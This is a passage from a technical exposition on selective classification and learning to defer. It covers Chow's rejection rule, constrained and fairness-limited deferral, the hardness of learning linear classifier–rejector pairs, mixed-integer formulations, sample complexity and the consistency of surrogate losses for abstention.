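The curve of error rate against rejection rate can have gaps. One of Chow's examples has two equally common classes and a single number as input, spread evenly from 0 to 1 for the first class and from 0.5 to 2.5 for the second. Between 0.5 and 1, the first class has a posterior of 2/3 everywhere, so any threshold on the posterior rejects either the whole overlap (37.5% of inputs, leaving no errors) or nothing (leaving 12.5% errors). A system limited to rejecting 15% of inputs could reject those in the overlap at random with probability 0.4,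 which would reduce the error rate to 7.5%. Rejecting only the inputs between 0.5 and 0.7 would give the same rejection and error rates.

### Three formulations with one solution

Work on abstention under limits often goes by the name selective classification, and its main measure is the selective risk, the average loss on the inputs that the system answers. Franc and colleagues compare three ways to state the problem:

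- Cost-based: minimise the total cost, given a price for each rejection.
- Bounded abstention: minimise the selective risk, given a minimum coverage.
- Bounded improvement (a limit on error): maximise the coverage, given a maximum selective risk.

They prove that the same kind of rule solves all three problems. The system uses the Bayes classifier, which gives the answer with the lowest expected loss. It answers when that expected loss is below a threshold, rejects when it is above, and answers with some fixed probability when it equals the threshold. In the cost-based problem, the threshold equals the price of rejecting, and the choice at the threshold does not matter. In the other two, the limit and the distribution of inputs determine the threshold and the probability of answering there. The rule needs no randomness if the inputs exactly at the threshold have zero total probability.

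The result holds for any finite set of classes and any non-negative loss, but it assumes that the true probabilities are known and that the classifier and the rejection rule can be any functions. If the classifier is fixed and imperfect, the best rejection rule has the same form, but it uses that classifier's expected loss instead of the lowest possible expected loss. The theorem does not cover rejectors from a restricted family, such as linear functions.

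A limit on the selective risk can permit some very doubtful answers. In the example of the 1,000 films, answering the 960 easier ones gives 30 errors, a selective risk of about 3.1%. If the maximum is 4%, the system can also answer about 20 of the 40 hardest films, each with a 45% chance of error. Few hospitals that set a 4% target would intend this. The equivalent price is 0.45 per rejection, and seeing that number might persuade the hospital to choose a stricter limit.

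For abstention, only the ranking of inputs by expected loss matters. Franc and colleagues call any score that gives this ranking a proper uncertainty score, and show that it is enough to build the optimal rule for all three problems. If the limit changes, engineers only have to move the threshold, whereas with methods that build a price into training, they must retrain the model for each new price.

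If the limit is on the error rate of the whole system, the procedure is similar: defer the inputs with the largest gains until the error rate falls to the limit. Unlike abstention, deferral may not be able to meet the limit. In the five-input example, deferral can lower the error rate by at most 0.16, so a limit that requires a larger reduction would need a better expert or a better classifier.

### Several limits at once

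The hospital may have to meet more than one limit, such as a cap on referrals and a cap on the difference between patient groups. Charusaie and Samadi solve this problem by generalising the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. A test decides whether data x came from a distribution with density g₀ or one with density g₁. According to the lemma, if the probability of wrongly rejecting g₀ may be at most α, the test most likely to reject g₀ correctly is the one that rejects it when g₁(x)/g₀(x) exceeds a constant k, chosen so that the probability of wrongly rejecting g₀ equals α. The ratio measures the increase in the probability of correct rejection per unit increase in the probability of wrong rejection, much as the gain used to rank deferrals measures the benefit of each one.

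In the general version, each option (the K classes and deferral) has a value ψ₀ for the objective and an amount ψ_i that it uses up of each limit i. All of these depend on x. The optimal rule chooses the option with the largest

ψ₀(x) − Σ_i k_i ψ_i(x)

where the k_i are constants. With accuracy as the objective, ψ₀ is η_k(x) for class k and a(x) for deferral. A limit on referrals uses 0 for every class and 1 for deferral, so the rule defers when a(x) − k exceeds the largest posterior, as before.

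The theorem requires that the limits lie strictly inside the set of values that some rule, possibly randomised, can achieve. The theorem's rule is then best among those that meet every limit exactly. If no k_i is negative, it is also best among those that stay at or below the limits.

Under a fairness limit, the charge for deferral depends on what the expert is likely to say. Demographic parity requires a system to give positive answers at similar rates in two groups. Suppose the groups are equally large and k is 0.05. The rule charges 0.10 for a positive answer in one group and gives a credit of 0.10 for one in the other. When the program itself answers, it says "positive" if the probability of that label is above 0.55 in the first group or above 0.45 in the second. If the expert would say "positive" with probability 0.7 about a person in the first group, the charge for deferring that person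 is 0.07. Charusaie and Samadi stress that a fair program and a fair expert can still form an unfair system, so the classifier and the rejector must be chosen together.

With one limit, the share of the limit that the rule uses changes monotonically with k, so a simple search finds k. With several limits, their algorithm searches combinations exhaustively, and their guarantees for finite data cover only one limit. They tested the method on predictions of reoffending for 7,214 criminal defendants, using human judgements of 1,000 cases. It produced lower disparities between white and non-white defendants than two earlier methods, but was not necessarily more accurate when disparity was ignored. In a second test, on census income data, the system stayed within its fairness limits on new data, but the expert was simulated.

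Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, give guarantees for rules that must meet several limits at once, including limits on rejections, errors, group differences and "churn", the share of answers that differ from those of an older system. The guarantees require that some randomised rule stay strictly within every limit. Each limit then has a multiplier that is zero unless the limit binds, and the optimal rule picks the option with the lowest expected loss plus the penalties set by these multipliers.

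Chzhen and colleagues then smooth the rule to make the multipliers easier to find. The smoothed rule picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(−β × total cost), where β sets how strongly it favours low-cost options. At the best multipliers, it still meets every limit and adds at most log(m)/β to the risk, where m is the number of options. With three classes plus abstention and β = 100, this bound is 0.014. Once a base model has estimated the losses and charges, the search for the multipliers needs only unlabelled inputs. The final guarantee weakens as those estimates get worse. Smoothing also makes nearly every decision random to some degree, so two identical films may get different decisions.

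### Separate error limits for each class

A classifier can meet an overall error limit and still do badly on a rare class. If 2% of films show pneumonia, a program that misses them all can still have an error rate of 2%. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, minimise abstention for two classes, with a separate error limit for each. They learn one region of inputs for each class, large enough to contain all but the permitted share of that class, and the system abstains where the regions overlap. Abstentions do not count as errors, so both limits can be met even when the classes are hard to separate, if necessary by abstaining on every input.

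Kalan and colleagues show that the best learner's excess abstention shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d measures the complexity of the family of rules. In the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. They also construct a case in which every non-random rule in the family must abstain on all inputs to keep both errors strictly below their limits, although a rule exactly at the limits need never abstain.

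Randomization can also correct a small overshoot. Suppose the error limit for a class is 5%, but its learned region may miss up to 6% of the class's inputs. Using that region with probability 5/6, and otherwise a region that contains every input, lowers the expected error to at most 5% but increases abstention.

In experiments that limited the error on each class to 5%, their neural networks abstained less than an earlier method that thresholds estimated class probabilities. On simulated telescope data, the better of their two training losses led to abstention on 43% of inputs, against 60% for the earlier method. The network trained with that loss misclassified 4.2% of all inputs in one class and 4.9% in the other, or about 8% of the inputs it answered. On some other datasets, the networks slightly exceeded a limit. The earlier method also used a simpler kind of probability estimate instead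 of a neural network, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the new formulation.

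## Why can the deferral loss not be minimised directly?

The optimal rules assume known probabilities, but a hospital has only its records. The obvious way to train a system is to choose the model parameters that minimise the average deferral loss on these records. Several things make this difficult, and smoothing the loss removes only one of them.

### A loss made of steps

Most models learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss changes with each parameter and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the true class of a film is 1, and the model's scores are 2.0 for class 1, 1.5 for class 2 and 0.5 for deferring. The system answers correctly, so the loss is 0. Raising the score of class 2 to 1.9 doesn't change the loss. Once that score passes 2.0, the loss jumps to 1 and stays there. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where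 it does not exist. The average loss over many films is still a step function of the parameters, so gradient descent never changes the parameters, even if the system gets every film wrong.

The true risk can still have a nonzero slope. If films vary continuously, a slight shift in the boundary between two decisions changes the decision for only a small share of them, so the risk changes gradually. But gradient descent estimates this slope by averaging the slopes for individual films, which are all zero.

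In their 2025 work on several experts, Mao and colleagues say the deferral loss is intractable because it is neither continuous nor differentiable. This rules out gradient descent, but not other methods. A linear model can split a training set in only a limited number of ways, and with very few features a computer can try them all. A straight line can divide 1,000 points in the plane into two labelled groups in at most 999,002 ways, so a linear classifier and a linear rejector have at most about 10¹² combinations. With 30 features, the limit for a single linear function is more than 10⁵⁷.

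### Good models with a bad average

A function is convex if its value halfway between two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a method that only moves downhill cannot get stuck somewhere worse. The deferral loss is not convex in the scores. Take one case whose true class is 1 and whose deferral cost is 0.3:

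| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Defer | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4 | 3 | 0 | Class 1 | 0 |
| Second model | 0 | 3 | 4 | Defer | 0.3 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 3 | 2 | Class 2 | 1 |

If the loss were convex, the loss at the average would be at most 0.15. Averaging the weights of two linear models also averages their scores, so the weights halfway between two reasonable settings can be much worse than either.

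The non-convexity comes from the threshold that turns the model's scores into a decision, here the choice of the largest score, and not from the costs themselves. Suppose the system instead chooses at random, answering class 1 with probability p₁, answering class 2 with probability p₂ and deferring with probability p₃. Its expected loss is p₂ + 0.3p₃, which is linear in the probabilities and therefore convex. For example, a fair coin flip between answering class 1 and deferring has an expected loss of 0.15, the average of the losses from always answering class 1 (0) and always deferring (0.3).

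A restricted model, such as a linear one, makes the problem harder because it cannot choose the best decision for each film separately. Choosing at random between two linear models does not generally give another linear model. Allowing such mixtures would make the risk linear in the probability assigned to each model, but some single model would always do at least as well as the best mixture, and finding that model is the original problem.

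### Smoothing removes the steps only

A common way to remove the steps is to apply a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(score). The system's loss on a film is then the average cost of the options, weighted by these probabilities, and it changes smoothly with the scores. In the example, the first model has a smoothed loss of 0.27 and the second 0.48, an average of 0.38. The model halfway between them has a higher loss, 0.64, so the smoothed loss is still not convex.

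This is the same problem as choosing among actions with different average rewards, where each reward is minus the cost. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the expected reward under a softmax can be non-concave even when there is only one situation to decide about. (Concavity is to maximisation what convexity is to minimisation.) The paper also shows that gradient methods can still reach the best action if each score can vary freely, and that the gap to the best expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. So for a single film, non-convexity slows the search but does not stop it.

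Gradient descent on the smoothed loss can be very slow. The slope of this loss with respect to the score of option i is p_i × (cost of option i − average cost). At scores of (2, 3, 2), the slope for class 1 is about −0.14. At scores of (0, 10, 0), the model is almost certain of the wrong class, and the slope is about −0.000045, which is about 3,000 times smaller. Gradient descent therefore makes the least progress on the films that the model gets wrong with the most confidence.

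*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) describes restricted scores as a second difficulty, separate from the softmax. When the scores are linear functions of shared features, the model cannot come close to every set of probabilities, so improving the result on one film may worsen it on another.

### Hard even when a perfect solution exists

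The steps in a loss do not by themselves make it hard to minimise. The zero-one loss has steps, but in ordinary classification with two classes, 0 and 1, it can be minimised efficiently if some linear classifier labels every training film correctly. A linear classifier answers 1 when a weighted sum of the features, w·x, is positive, and 0 otherwise. It is also called a halfspace, after the set of inputs on one side of its boundary. Finding one that labels every training film correctly means finding weights w with w·x_i ≥ 1 for every film of class 1 and w·x_i ≤ −1 for every film of class 0. Linear programming solves these inequalities in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

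Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Should Predict?* that adding a linear rejector changes this. They consider two classes and a single expert who charges no fee, with one halfspace as the classifier and another as the rejector. For any constant ε > 0, even if some such pair makes no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε unless NP = RP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to verify. RP is the class that a fast randomised algorithm can solve if it may sometimes miss a "yes". Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ.

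An error rate of 1/2 requires no learning, because one of the two constant answers is right on at least half of the films. The theorem therefore means that when a perfect system exists, it can be infeasible to find one that does even slightly better than a constant answer.

The difficulty comes from the choice that deferral adds. If the expert misreads a film, a perfect system must keep the film and classify it correctly, which gives one linear inequality for the rejector and one for the classifier. If the expert reads the film correctly, the system can defer it or classify it correctly, so only one of two inequalities has to hold. If we knew which films to defer, linear programming could find both halfspaces quickly. But if the expert is right on 150 of 200 films, there are 2¹⁵⁰ possible sets of films to defer.

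The proof makes use of an older problem, learning an intersection of two halfspaces. The input is a set of labelled points, together with a guarantee that two halfspaces f₁ and f₂ exist such that a point has label 1 exactly when f₁ and f₂ are both 1. The task is to find two halfspaces that reproduce the labels. Mozannar and colleagues turn this into a deferral problem in three steps:

1. Keep the points and their labels, and add an expert who always answers 0.
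2. Use f₁ as the classifier.
3. Defer wherever f₂ is 0. This region is also a halfspace, since it is the other side of the same boundary.

The system's answer then equals "f₁ and f₂" in every case:

| f₁ | f₂ | f₁ and f₂ | Who answers | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Classifier | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Classifier | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Expert | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Expert | 0 |

The translation also works in reverse, so any classifier and rejector for the new problem give two halfspaces with the same error rate on the old one. A fast algorithm for deferral would therefore also solve the intersection problem quickly. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that finding an exact solution for intersections is NP-hard. Khot and Saket, in *On Hardness of Learning Intersection of Two Halfspaces*, proved that doing even slightly better than chance is hard unless NP = RP, and the deferral theorem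 depends on the same condition.

The 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how much time any algorithm needs to solve the logic problem 3-SAT, does not affect this theorem. The theorem rests on a different assumption, and the new algorithms, as described in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), are still far slower than polynomial time.

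### How far the theorem reaches

Khot and Saket's hardness result holds even if the learner may output any function of a fixed number of halfspaces. This is more than the deferral theorem needs, so the result also covers the design with a single model and an extra label. If the expert always answers 0 and the three linear scores are 0 for class 1, −w₁·x for class 0 and −w₂·x for deferring, the system answers 1 exactly when w₁·x and w₂·x are both positive, so this model can also represent any intersection of two halfspaces. Every decision of such a model depends only on three pairwise comparisons between scores, each of which is a halfspace. Training it is therefore just as hard in the worst case.

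Requiring every point to lie some distance from the boundaries, called a margin, does not remove the difficulty in general. *Intersection of Halfspaces* notes that with a margin, the Perceptron algorithm learns a single halfspace efficiently, but finding an intersection of any constant number of halfspaces with an error rate below 1/2 remains hard.

The theorem does not cover learners that may output any kind of program. Tiegel (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, notes that nobody knows whether such a learner can run in polynomial time for even two halfspaces. According to *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017), there was no known proof of NP-hardness even for learners that use polynomial boundaries of a fixed degree instead of flat ones. A large neural network might therefore learn quickly to imitate a perfect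 linear pair, though it would not itself be linear. The theorem is also about the worst case, and real films need not resemble the point sets that Khot and Saket constructed. The theorem does rule out a convex replacement loss that is easy to minimise and always leads to a perfect linear pair when one exists.

When no perfect pair exists, the problem is hard because it includes ordinary linear classification with noisy labels. Mozannar and colleagues show this by taking a set of labelled points and adding an expert who is always wrong. Deferring then never helps, so the classifier alone makes no more errors than the whole system, and any algorithm that finds a good pair also finds a good linear classifier. But even if some halfspace classifies 99% of the points correctly, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find one that gets even 51% right, unless P = NP. Deferral makes the problem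 hard even without label noise.

### Solving the linear problem exactly

A problem that is hard in the worst case may still be manageable at moderate size. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the search for the best linear pair as a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Linear models are of practical interest here because they need fewer of the expensive training records, and engineers can apply them to the features computed by a large pre-trained network.

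Let the two classes be −1 and +1, and let w and v be the weights of the classifier and the rejector. The program has three variables for each film i:

- t_i is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right.
- r_i is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers.
- φ_i is the classifier's error after allowing for deferral.

Let e_i be 1 if the expert is wrong on film i and 0 otherwise, which the records already show. The number of errors is the sum over films of (1 − r_i)t_i + r_i e_i. The first term multiplies two unknowns, so this objective is quadratic. But because both unknowns are 0 or 1,

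(1 − r_i) t_i = max(0, t_i − r_i)

Both sides equal 1 when the classifier is wrong and the system does not defer, and 0 in the other three cases. The program can therefore minimise the sum of φ_i + r_i e_i subject to φ_i ≥ t_i − r_i and φ_i ≥ 0. At the minimum, each φ_i equals the larger of its two lower bounds, max(t_i − r_i, 0), as required. The objective and constraints are now linear.

The remaining constraints connect t_i and r_i to the weights:

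B t_i ≥ γ − y_i (w·x_i)

v·x_i ≤ B r_i + γ(r_i − 1)

v·x_i ≥ B(r_i − 1) + γ r_i

Here B is an upper limit on the size of the scores and γ is a small positive margin. If the classifier is wrong, y_i(w·x_i) is negative, so the right-hand side of the first constraint is positive and t_i has to be 1. If the classifier is right by at least γ, t_i can be 0. The other two constraints keep the rejector's score v·x_i between γ and B when r_i = 1, and between −B and −γ when r_i = 0.

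The method assumes that the best pair keeps every training film at least γ away from both boundaries. The exact margin need not be known, and the published code uses 0.00001, but γ cannot be zero. If it were, v = 0 would satisfy the constraints for any choice of r_i, and the program could defer exactly the films that the expert reads correctly without finding a rule that applies to new films.

With n films and D features, the program has 2n binary variables, n + 2D continuous variables and 4n constraints, not counting simple bounds such as φ_i ≥ 0. For 1,000 films and 30 features, that is 2,000 binary variables, 1,060 continuous variables and 4,000 constraints. A fee of β for the expert would only add β r_i per film to the objective.

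With more than two classes, the classifier has one weight vector per class. For each film and each wrong class, an extra binary variable records whether the true class scores higher, and t_i can be 0 only if the true class scores higher than every wrong class. The number of binary variables rises to (K + 1)n for K classes, or 11,000 for 1,000 films and ten classes.

The program can also include limits like those in the previous section. To defer at most a share b of the training films, we constrain the r_i to sum to at most bn. For fairness, Mozannar and colleagues require the average of φ_i + r_i e_i to be the same in two groups of patients. As written, this constraint does not guarantee equal error rates, because each φ_i has a lower limit but no upper one. The solver can raise φ_i above the true error in the group with fewer errors until the averages match. In effect, the program minimises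 the error rate of the worse-off group.

Mozannar and colleagues used a commercial solver, Gurobi, and found that the biggest bottleneck was the number of training films, since run time grew with it. Run time also grew with the number of features until there were about as many features as films, and then fell. With that many features, a hyperplane can usually separate the films whatever their labels, so there are many perfect solutions.

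A weak initial lower bound helps to explain the long run times. Solvers of this type usually begin by letting the binary variables take fractional values, which gives an easy linear program and a lower bound on the number of errors. They then split the problem into cases until the bound meets the best solution found so far. In this program, the first bound is close to zero for any data, because setting w and v to zero and every t_i and r_i to γ/B satisfies all the constraints. The solver can stop early if it finds a perfect pair, but otherwise it has to rule out better pairs case by case.

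### Too little data is a separate problem

Even with unlimited computing power, the training records might not be enough to identify the best rule. In one synthetic test by Mozannar and colleagues, with noisy labels and 1,000 training cases, the pair found by the exact program had an error rate of 11.2% on new data, while the best possible rate was about 7.5%. They advise careful regularisation, which penalises large weights, to keep the program from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

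They also prove a limit on this kind of gap. If q is the probability that the expert is wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new data exceeds the training error rate by at most

[2BD√(2 log D) + 10√(log(2/δ))] / √(nq)

For B = 1, 30 features, 1,000 films, q = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, this formula gives about 10, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 10 million films. Even so, by this formula the number of films needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. The hardness theorem is therefore about the time needed to search for a good pair, and it would hold even if the records contained all the necessary information.

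For abstention, *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) measures much more precisely how much data a learner needs. It studies tests in which a right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Rescaled so that an error has a loss of 1, this is Chow's setting with an abstention cost of c = 1 − t. Jiang assumes two classes and noiseless labels that follow some rule from a known family, and asks how low a risk a learner with unlimited computing time can guarantee from n examples, whatever the true rule and the distribution of inputs.

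When c is at least 1/2, the option to abstain does not lower this risk, so the familiar two-class limit on useful values of c also holds when a learner must find the rule from data.

When c is below 1/2, the lowest guaranteed risk is cπ/n, up to constant factors, where π depends on the family of rules, on c and on n. To calculate π, take at most n + 1 inputs and two collections of their subsets, one of size k − 1 and the other of size k. Each smaller subset must lie in at least a of the larger ones, and each larger subset must contain at least b of the smaller ones. There must also be a fixed labelling of the inputs such that, for every subset in either collection, the family contains a rule that flips the labels of exactly the inputs in that subset. Jiang calls this a panel system, and its value is the smaller of a and bt/(1 − t). The number π is the largest value of any panel system that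 the family allows.

Abstention can lower the guaranteed risk by a factor of at most 1/(2c), depending on the family of rules. This limit is 2 at c = 0.25 and 5 at c = 0.1. The reduction reaches the limit when the labels follow no pattern, as with a list of unrelated facts. On a fact that was not in the training data, the learner can only guess, at an average cost of 1/2, or abstain, at a cost of c.

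Abstaining also reduces the loss by a factor of order 1/c for threshold rules on a number line, which answer 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly and the learner has seen 99 labelled examples. The cut-off must lie between the highest example labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1, a gap that contains about 2% of inputs on average. Placing the cut-off in the middle of the gap gives an error rate of about 0.5%, while abstaining throughout the gap gives an average loss of about 0.2% when c = 0.1.

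For halfspaces with two or more features, abstention helps by only a constant factor once there are enough examples, however low c is. If points lie around a circle, all labelled 0 except perhaps one, a straight line can cut off any single point, so a learner that has seen only zeros cannot rule out an exception among the unseen points. Abstaining on all of them adds a lot to the risk, while answering 0 everywhere is wrong on at most one. With an error cost of 1, a linear rule over D features needs on the order of (D + 1)/ε examples to guarantee a risk of ε, with or without abstention. For 30 features and a risk of 0.01, this is about 3,100 examples, before constant factors.

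A single halfspace is easy to compute when the labels are noiseless, and abstaining does little to reduce the number of examples it needs. Jiang's general learner, however, must solve a linear program over all the labellings that the family allows, and Jiang leaves open which families have a simpler rule that does about as well. These results assume a constant loss for abstaining, so they exclude the extra records needed to learn where an expert is reliable.

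## What must a replacement loss guarantee, and why did early multi-class attempts fail?

Because the deferral loss is hard to minimise, engineers train on a surrogate loss, a function of the model's scores that is easier to minimise, and then use a fixed rule to turn the scores into decisions. The scores with the lowest surrogate loss may still lead to the wrong decision. Abstention at a constant cost c is the simplest case to check, because Chow's rule, with its threshold of 1 − c on the largest posterior, gives the right decision for every film.

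### Getting the decision right for one film

Suppose a film has posteriors η_1, …, η_K and the model gives it the scores g. The conditional risk of a surrogate L is its average over the possible diagnoses:

C_L(g, η) = Σ_k η_k L(g, k)

As with the deferral loss, if the model can be any function, minimising the surrogate risk means minimising the conditional risk of each film. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if this always leads to the best decision. More exactly, for every set of posteriors, any scores that lead to a worse decision must have a conditional risk at least some fixed amount above the minimum, so training that gets close enough to the minimum avoids that decision. Many papers call this property calibration.

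Cross-entropy, the standard loss for neural networks, passes the test. With p_k as the softmax probability of class k, the loss on a film of class y is −log p_y. The conditional risk is lowest when every p_k equals η_k, so the system can simply apply Chow's rule to the p_k. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, proved that for prices below 1/2,

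excess abstention risk ≤ √(2 × excess cross-entropy risk)

where the excess cross-entropy risk is the distance above the lowest cross-entropy risk that any function can reach. Take the hazy film with posteriors of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and let c be 0.2. If the network estimates 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the system answers when it should abstain, and its expected cost is 0.30 instead of 0.20. The excess cross-entropy of these estimates is 0.072, so the bound allows a regret of up to 0.38, and the actual regret is 0.10.

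The abstention cost appears only in the threshold, so changing it requires no retraining. But the method depends on accurate probabilities, and when models are limited, Cortes and colleagues' objection to rejecting on low confidence applies to it. These two problems led researchers to look for losses that learn the abstention decision more directly.

### Guarantees for limited models

Bayes-consistency concerns the limit in which training reaches the minimum over all functions. It promises nothing about a linear model, or about a network whose training stopped slightly short. Mao and colleagues therefore prove a stronger kind of guarantee for abstention, called an H-consistency bound:

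R_abs(h) − R*_abs(H) + M_abs(H) ≤ Γ( R_L(h) − R*_L(H) + M_L(H) )

Here R_abs(h) and R_L(h) are the abstention risk and the surrogate risk of a model h, R*(H) is the lowest risk of any model in the hypothesis set H, and Γ is a function that goes to zero as its argument does. The inequality holds for every model in H, so it applies at every stage of training.

The extra terms M are minimizability gaps. For a loss L,

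M_L(H) = R*_L(H) − E_x[ min over h in H of the conditional risk at x ]

The gap is the extra expected loss from using one model for all films instead of the best member of H for each film. Suppose H contains only models that ignore the film and always give the same scores. Half of the films are certainly normal, the other half certainly show pneumonia, and c is 0.2. For any one film, some model in H gives the right answer, so the second term is 0. The best single model always abstains and has an expected loss of 0.2, so the gap for the abstention loss is 0.2.

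If H contains all functions, the gaps vanish for the usual losses, and the inequality implies Bayes-consistency. For a restricted H, a large gap can make the bound useless. For cross-entropy with an extra "abstain" label, the loss that Mozannar and Sontag introduced, Mao and colleagues obtain Γ(t) = √(2(2 − c)t). In the example, the surrogate's gap is log 2, or about 0.69. Even for the model with the lowest surrogate risk in H, the right-hand side is √(3.6 × 0.69) ≈ 1.58, although no abstention risk can exceed 1. That model always abstains, which is the best decision available, but this does not follow from the bound.

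The square root also makes the bound shrink slowly. With no gaps and c = 0.2, an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 guarantees an excess abstention risk of at most 0.19, and halving that bound requires reducing the excess surrogate risk to a quarter of its value.

### Two classes and the bent hinge

For two classes, +1 and −1, a model needs only one score f, which is positive when it favours +1. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(0, 1 − yf). Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) made it steeper for wrong answers. With z = yf, their loss is

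- 1 − az when z is below 0,
- 1 − z when z is between 0 and 1,
- 0 when z is above 1,

with a = (1 − c)/c. The ordinary hinge has a = 1.

The slope (1 − c)/c works for a simple reason. Let η be the probability of +1. The conditional risk consists of straight segments that meet at f = −1, 0 and 1, so it reaches its minimum at one of these points. Since 1 + a = 1/c, the values there are:

| Score f | Conditional risk | Multiplied by c | Corresponding decision |
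|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | η/c | η | Answer −1 |
| 0 | 1 | c | Abstain |
| 1 | (1 − η)/c | 1 − η | Answer +1 |

The third column contains the expected costs of the three decisions. The surrogate is therefore minimised at the decision with the lowest expected cost, which is the one Chow's rule chooses. With c = 0.2 the slope is 4. If η is 0.7, the conditional risks at scores of −1, 0 and 1 are 3.5, 1 and 1.5. The best score is 0, so the system abstains, which is correct because 0.7 is below the threshold of 0.8. The ordinary hinge gives 1.4, 1 and 0.6, so its best score is 1 and the system would answer.

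Trained scores are rarely exactly 0, so the system abstains when f is within a chosen distance of 0. Any distance between 0 and 1 preserves consistency, but Ni and colleagues point out that the choice strongly affects results in practice. The loss is convex only if a is at least 1, which means c is at most 1/2. This range covers every useful value of c for two classes.

Cortes and colleagues also built consistent two-class losses with a separate rejector r, which answers when r is positive. One version is

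e^{−α(yf − r)} + c·e^{−βr}

where α and β are positive constants. The first term penalises answering wrongly and the second penalises abstaining. At the best f, the conditional risk is

2√(η(1 − η)) · e^{αr} + c·e^{−βr}

Its slope at r = 0 is 2α√(η(1 − η)) − βc. If the slope is negative, the minimum lies at a positive r and the system answers. If it is positive, the system abstains. Chow's rule requires the slope to change sign exactly where the larger posterior is 1 − c, so β/α must equal 2√((1 − c)/c), which is 4 when c = 0.2. Because √(η(1 − η)) falls as the larger posterior rises from 1/2 to 1, this ratio gives the right decision at every η.

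### The step that fails with three classes

Ni and colleagues tried the natural extension, in which the loss compares the score of the true class with the score of every other class:

Σ_{k≠y} e^{α(g_k − g_y + r)} + c·e^{−βr}

Minimising over the class scores, one pair of classes at a time as before, leaves S(η)·e^{αr} + c·e^{−βr}, where S(η) is the sum of 2√(η_j η_k) over all pairs of classes. The slope at r = 0 is αS(η) − βc. This slope must be zero for every film on the border of Chow's rule, where the largest posterior is 1 − c.

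With two classes, the larger posterior fixes the other one, so S has a single value on the border. With three classes it does not. At c = 0.2:

| Posteriors | S(η) | Ratio β/α that puts the border in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.33 | 6.66 |

No ratio suits both films. With a ratio of 4, the system abstains too often. When the two less likely classes have equal posteriors, it abstains until the largest posterior reaches about 0.93, instead of 0.8. With a ratio of 6.66, it answers too often, even when two classes have a posterior of 0.5 each. The gap between the two ratios grows with the number of classes, and for ten classes at the same price they are 4 and 20.

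This loss still ranks the classes correctly, so only its rejector is wrong. Chow's rule depends only on the probability of the most likely class, while S also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. Cross-entropy has the same defect when used as the classification part of such a loss, because its minimum conditional risk is the entropy of the posteriors, which is 0.50 for the first film in the table and 0.64 for the second.

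Ni and colleagues generalised the example into a condition on any surrogate that is smooth and convex in a separate rejector r and whose conditional risk has positive curvature at r = 0. Once the conditional risk is minimised over the class scores, its slope at r = 0 must be zero on the whole border, so there the slope can depend only on the largest posterior. They proved that the exponential and logistic versions of their pairwise losses fail this condition when there are more than two classes. They left open whether every loss with a separate rejector must fail.

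They also ran experiments with logistic losses on synthetic data with eight classes and 10,000 training examples per class, setting β to each of the two conflicting values. At c = 0.4, one setting rejected nothing and the other rejected 28.8% of the test data. Thresholded cross-entropy, which came closest to the lowest possible risk, rejected 17.3%. At c = 0.2, however, the setting that was expected to reject too much rejected 23.2%, less than the 28.3% for cross-entropy.

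On five standard datasets, with small neural networks, cross-entropy matched or beat the alternatives. The hardest dataset was yeast, which has ten classes and only 1,000 training examples. On it, the models trained with separate-rejector losses abstained on every test case, even at c = 0.4, whereas the model trained with cross-entropy classified some cases at the same c and was right on 76.6% of them.

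In the same experiments, the cross-entropy system's estimated probabilities were too high on the covertype dataset. At c = 0.2, where Chow's rule requires at least an 80% chance of being right, the system was right on only 77.1% of the cases it answered. At c = 0.05, where the rule requires 95%, it was right on 82.0%. Theorems about the minimum of the loss do not guarantee that a trained network's probabilities will be accurate.

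### Reading the decision from the class scores

One solution is to drop the separate rejector and use the class scores to decide when to abstain. Thresholded cross-entropy does this, and Ramaswamy and colleagues did so without estimating probabilities, by extending the bent hinge loss to many classes. Their loss is also not smooth, whereas the condition of Ni and colleagues assumes smoothness.

One of their surrogates is the Crammer–Singer loss, an older multi-class hinge: max(0, 1 + highest rival score − score of the true class). When the cost of abstaining is 1/2, the conditional risk is 1 if all the scores are equal. If class k leads each of the others by exactly 1, it is 2(1 − η_k). Halving these risks gives 1/2 and 1 − η_k, the costs of abstaining and of answering k, so the argument from the two-class table carries over. The system answers when the gap between the two highest scores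 exceeds a threshold τ between 0 and 1.

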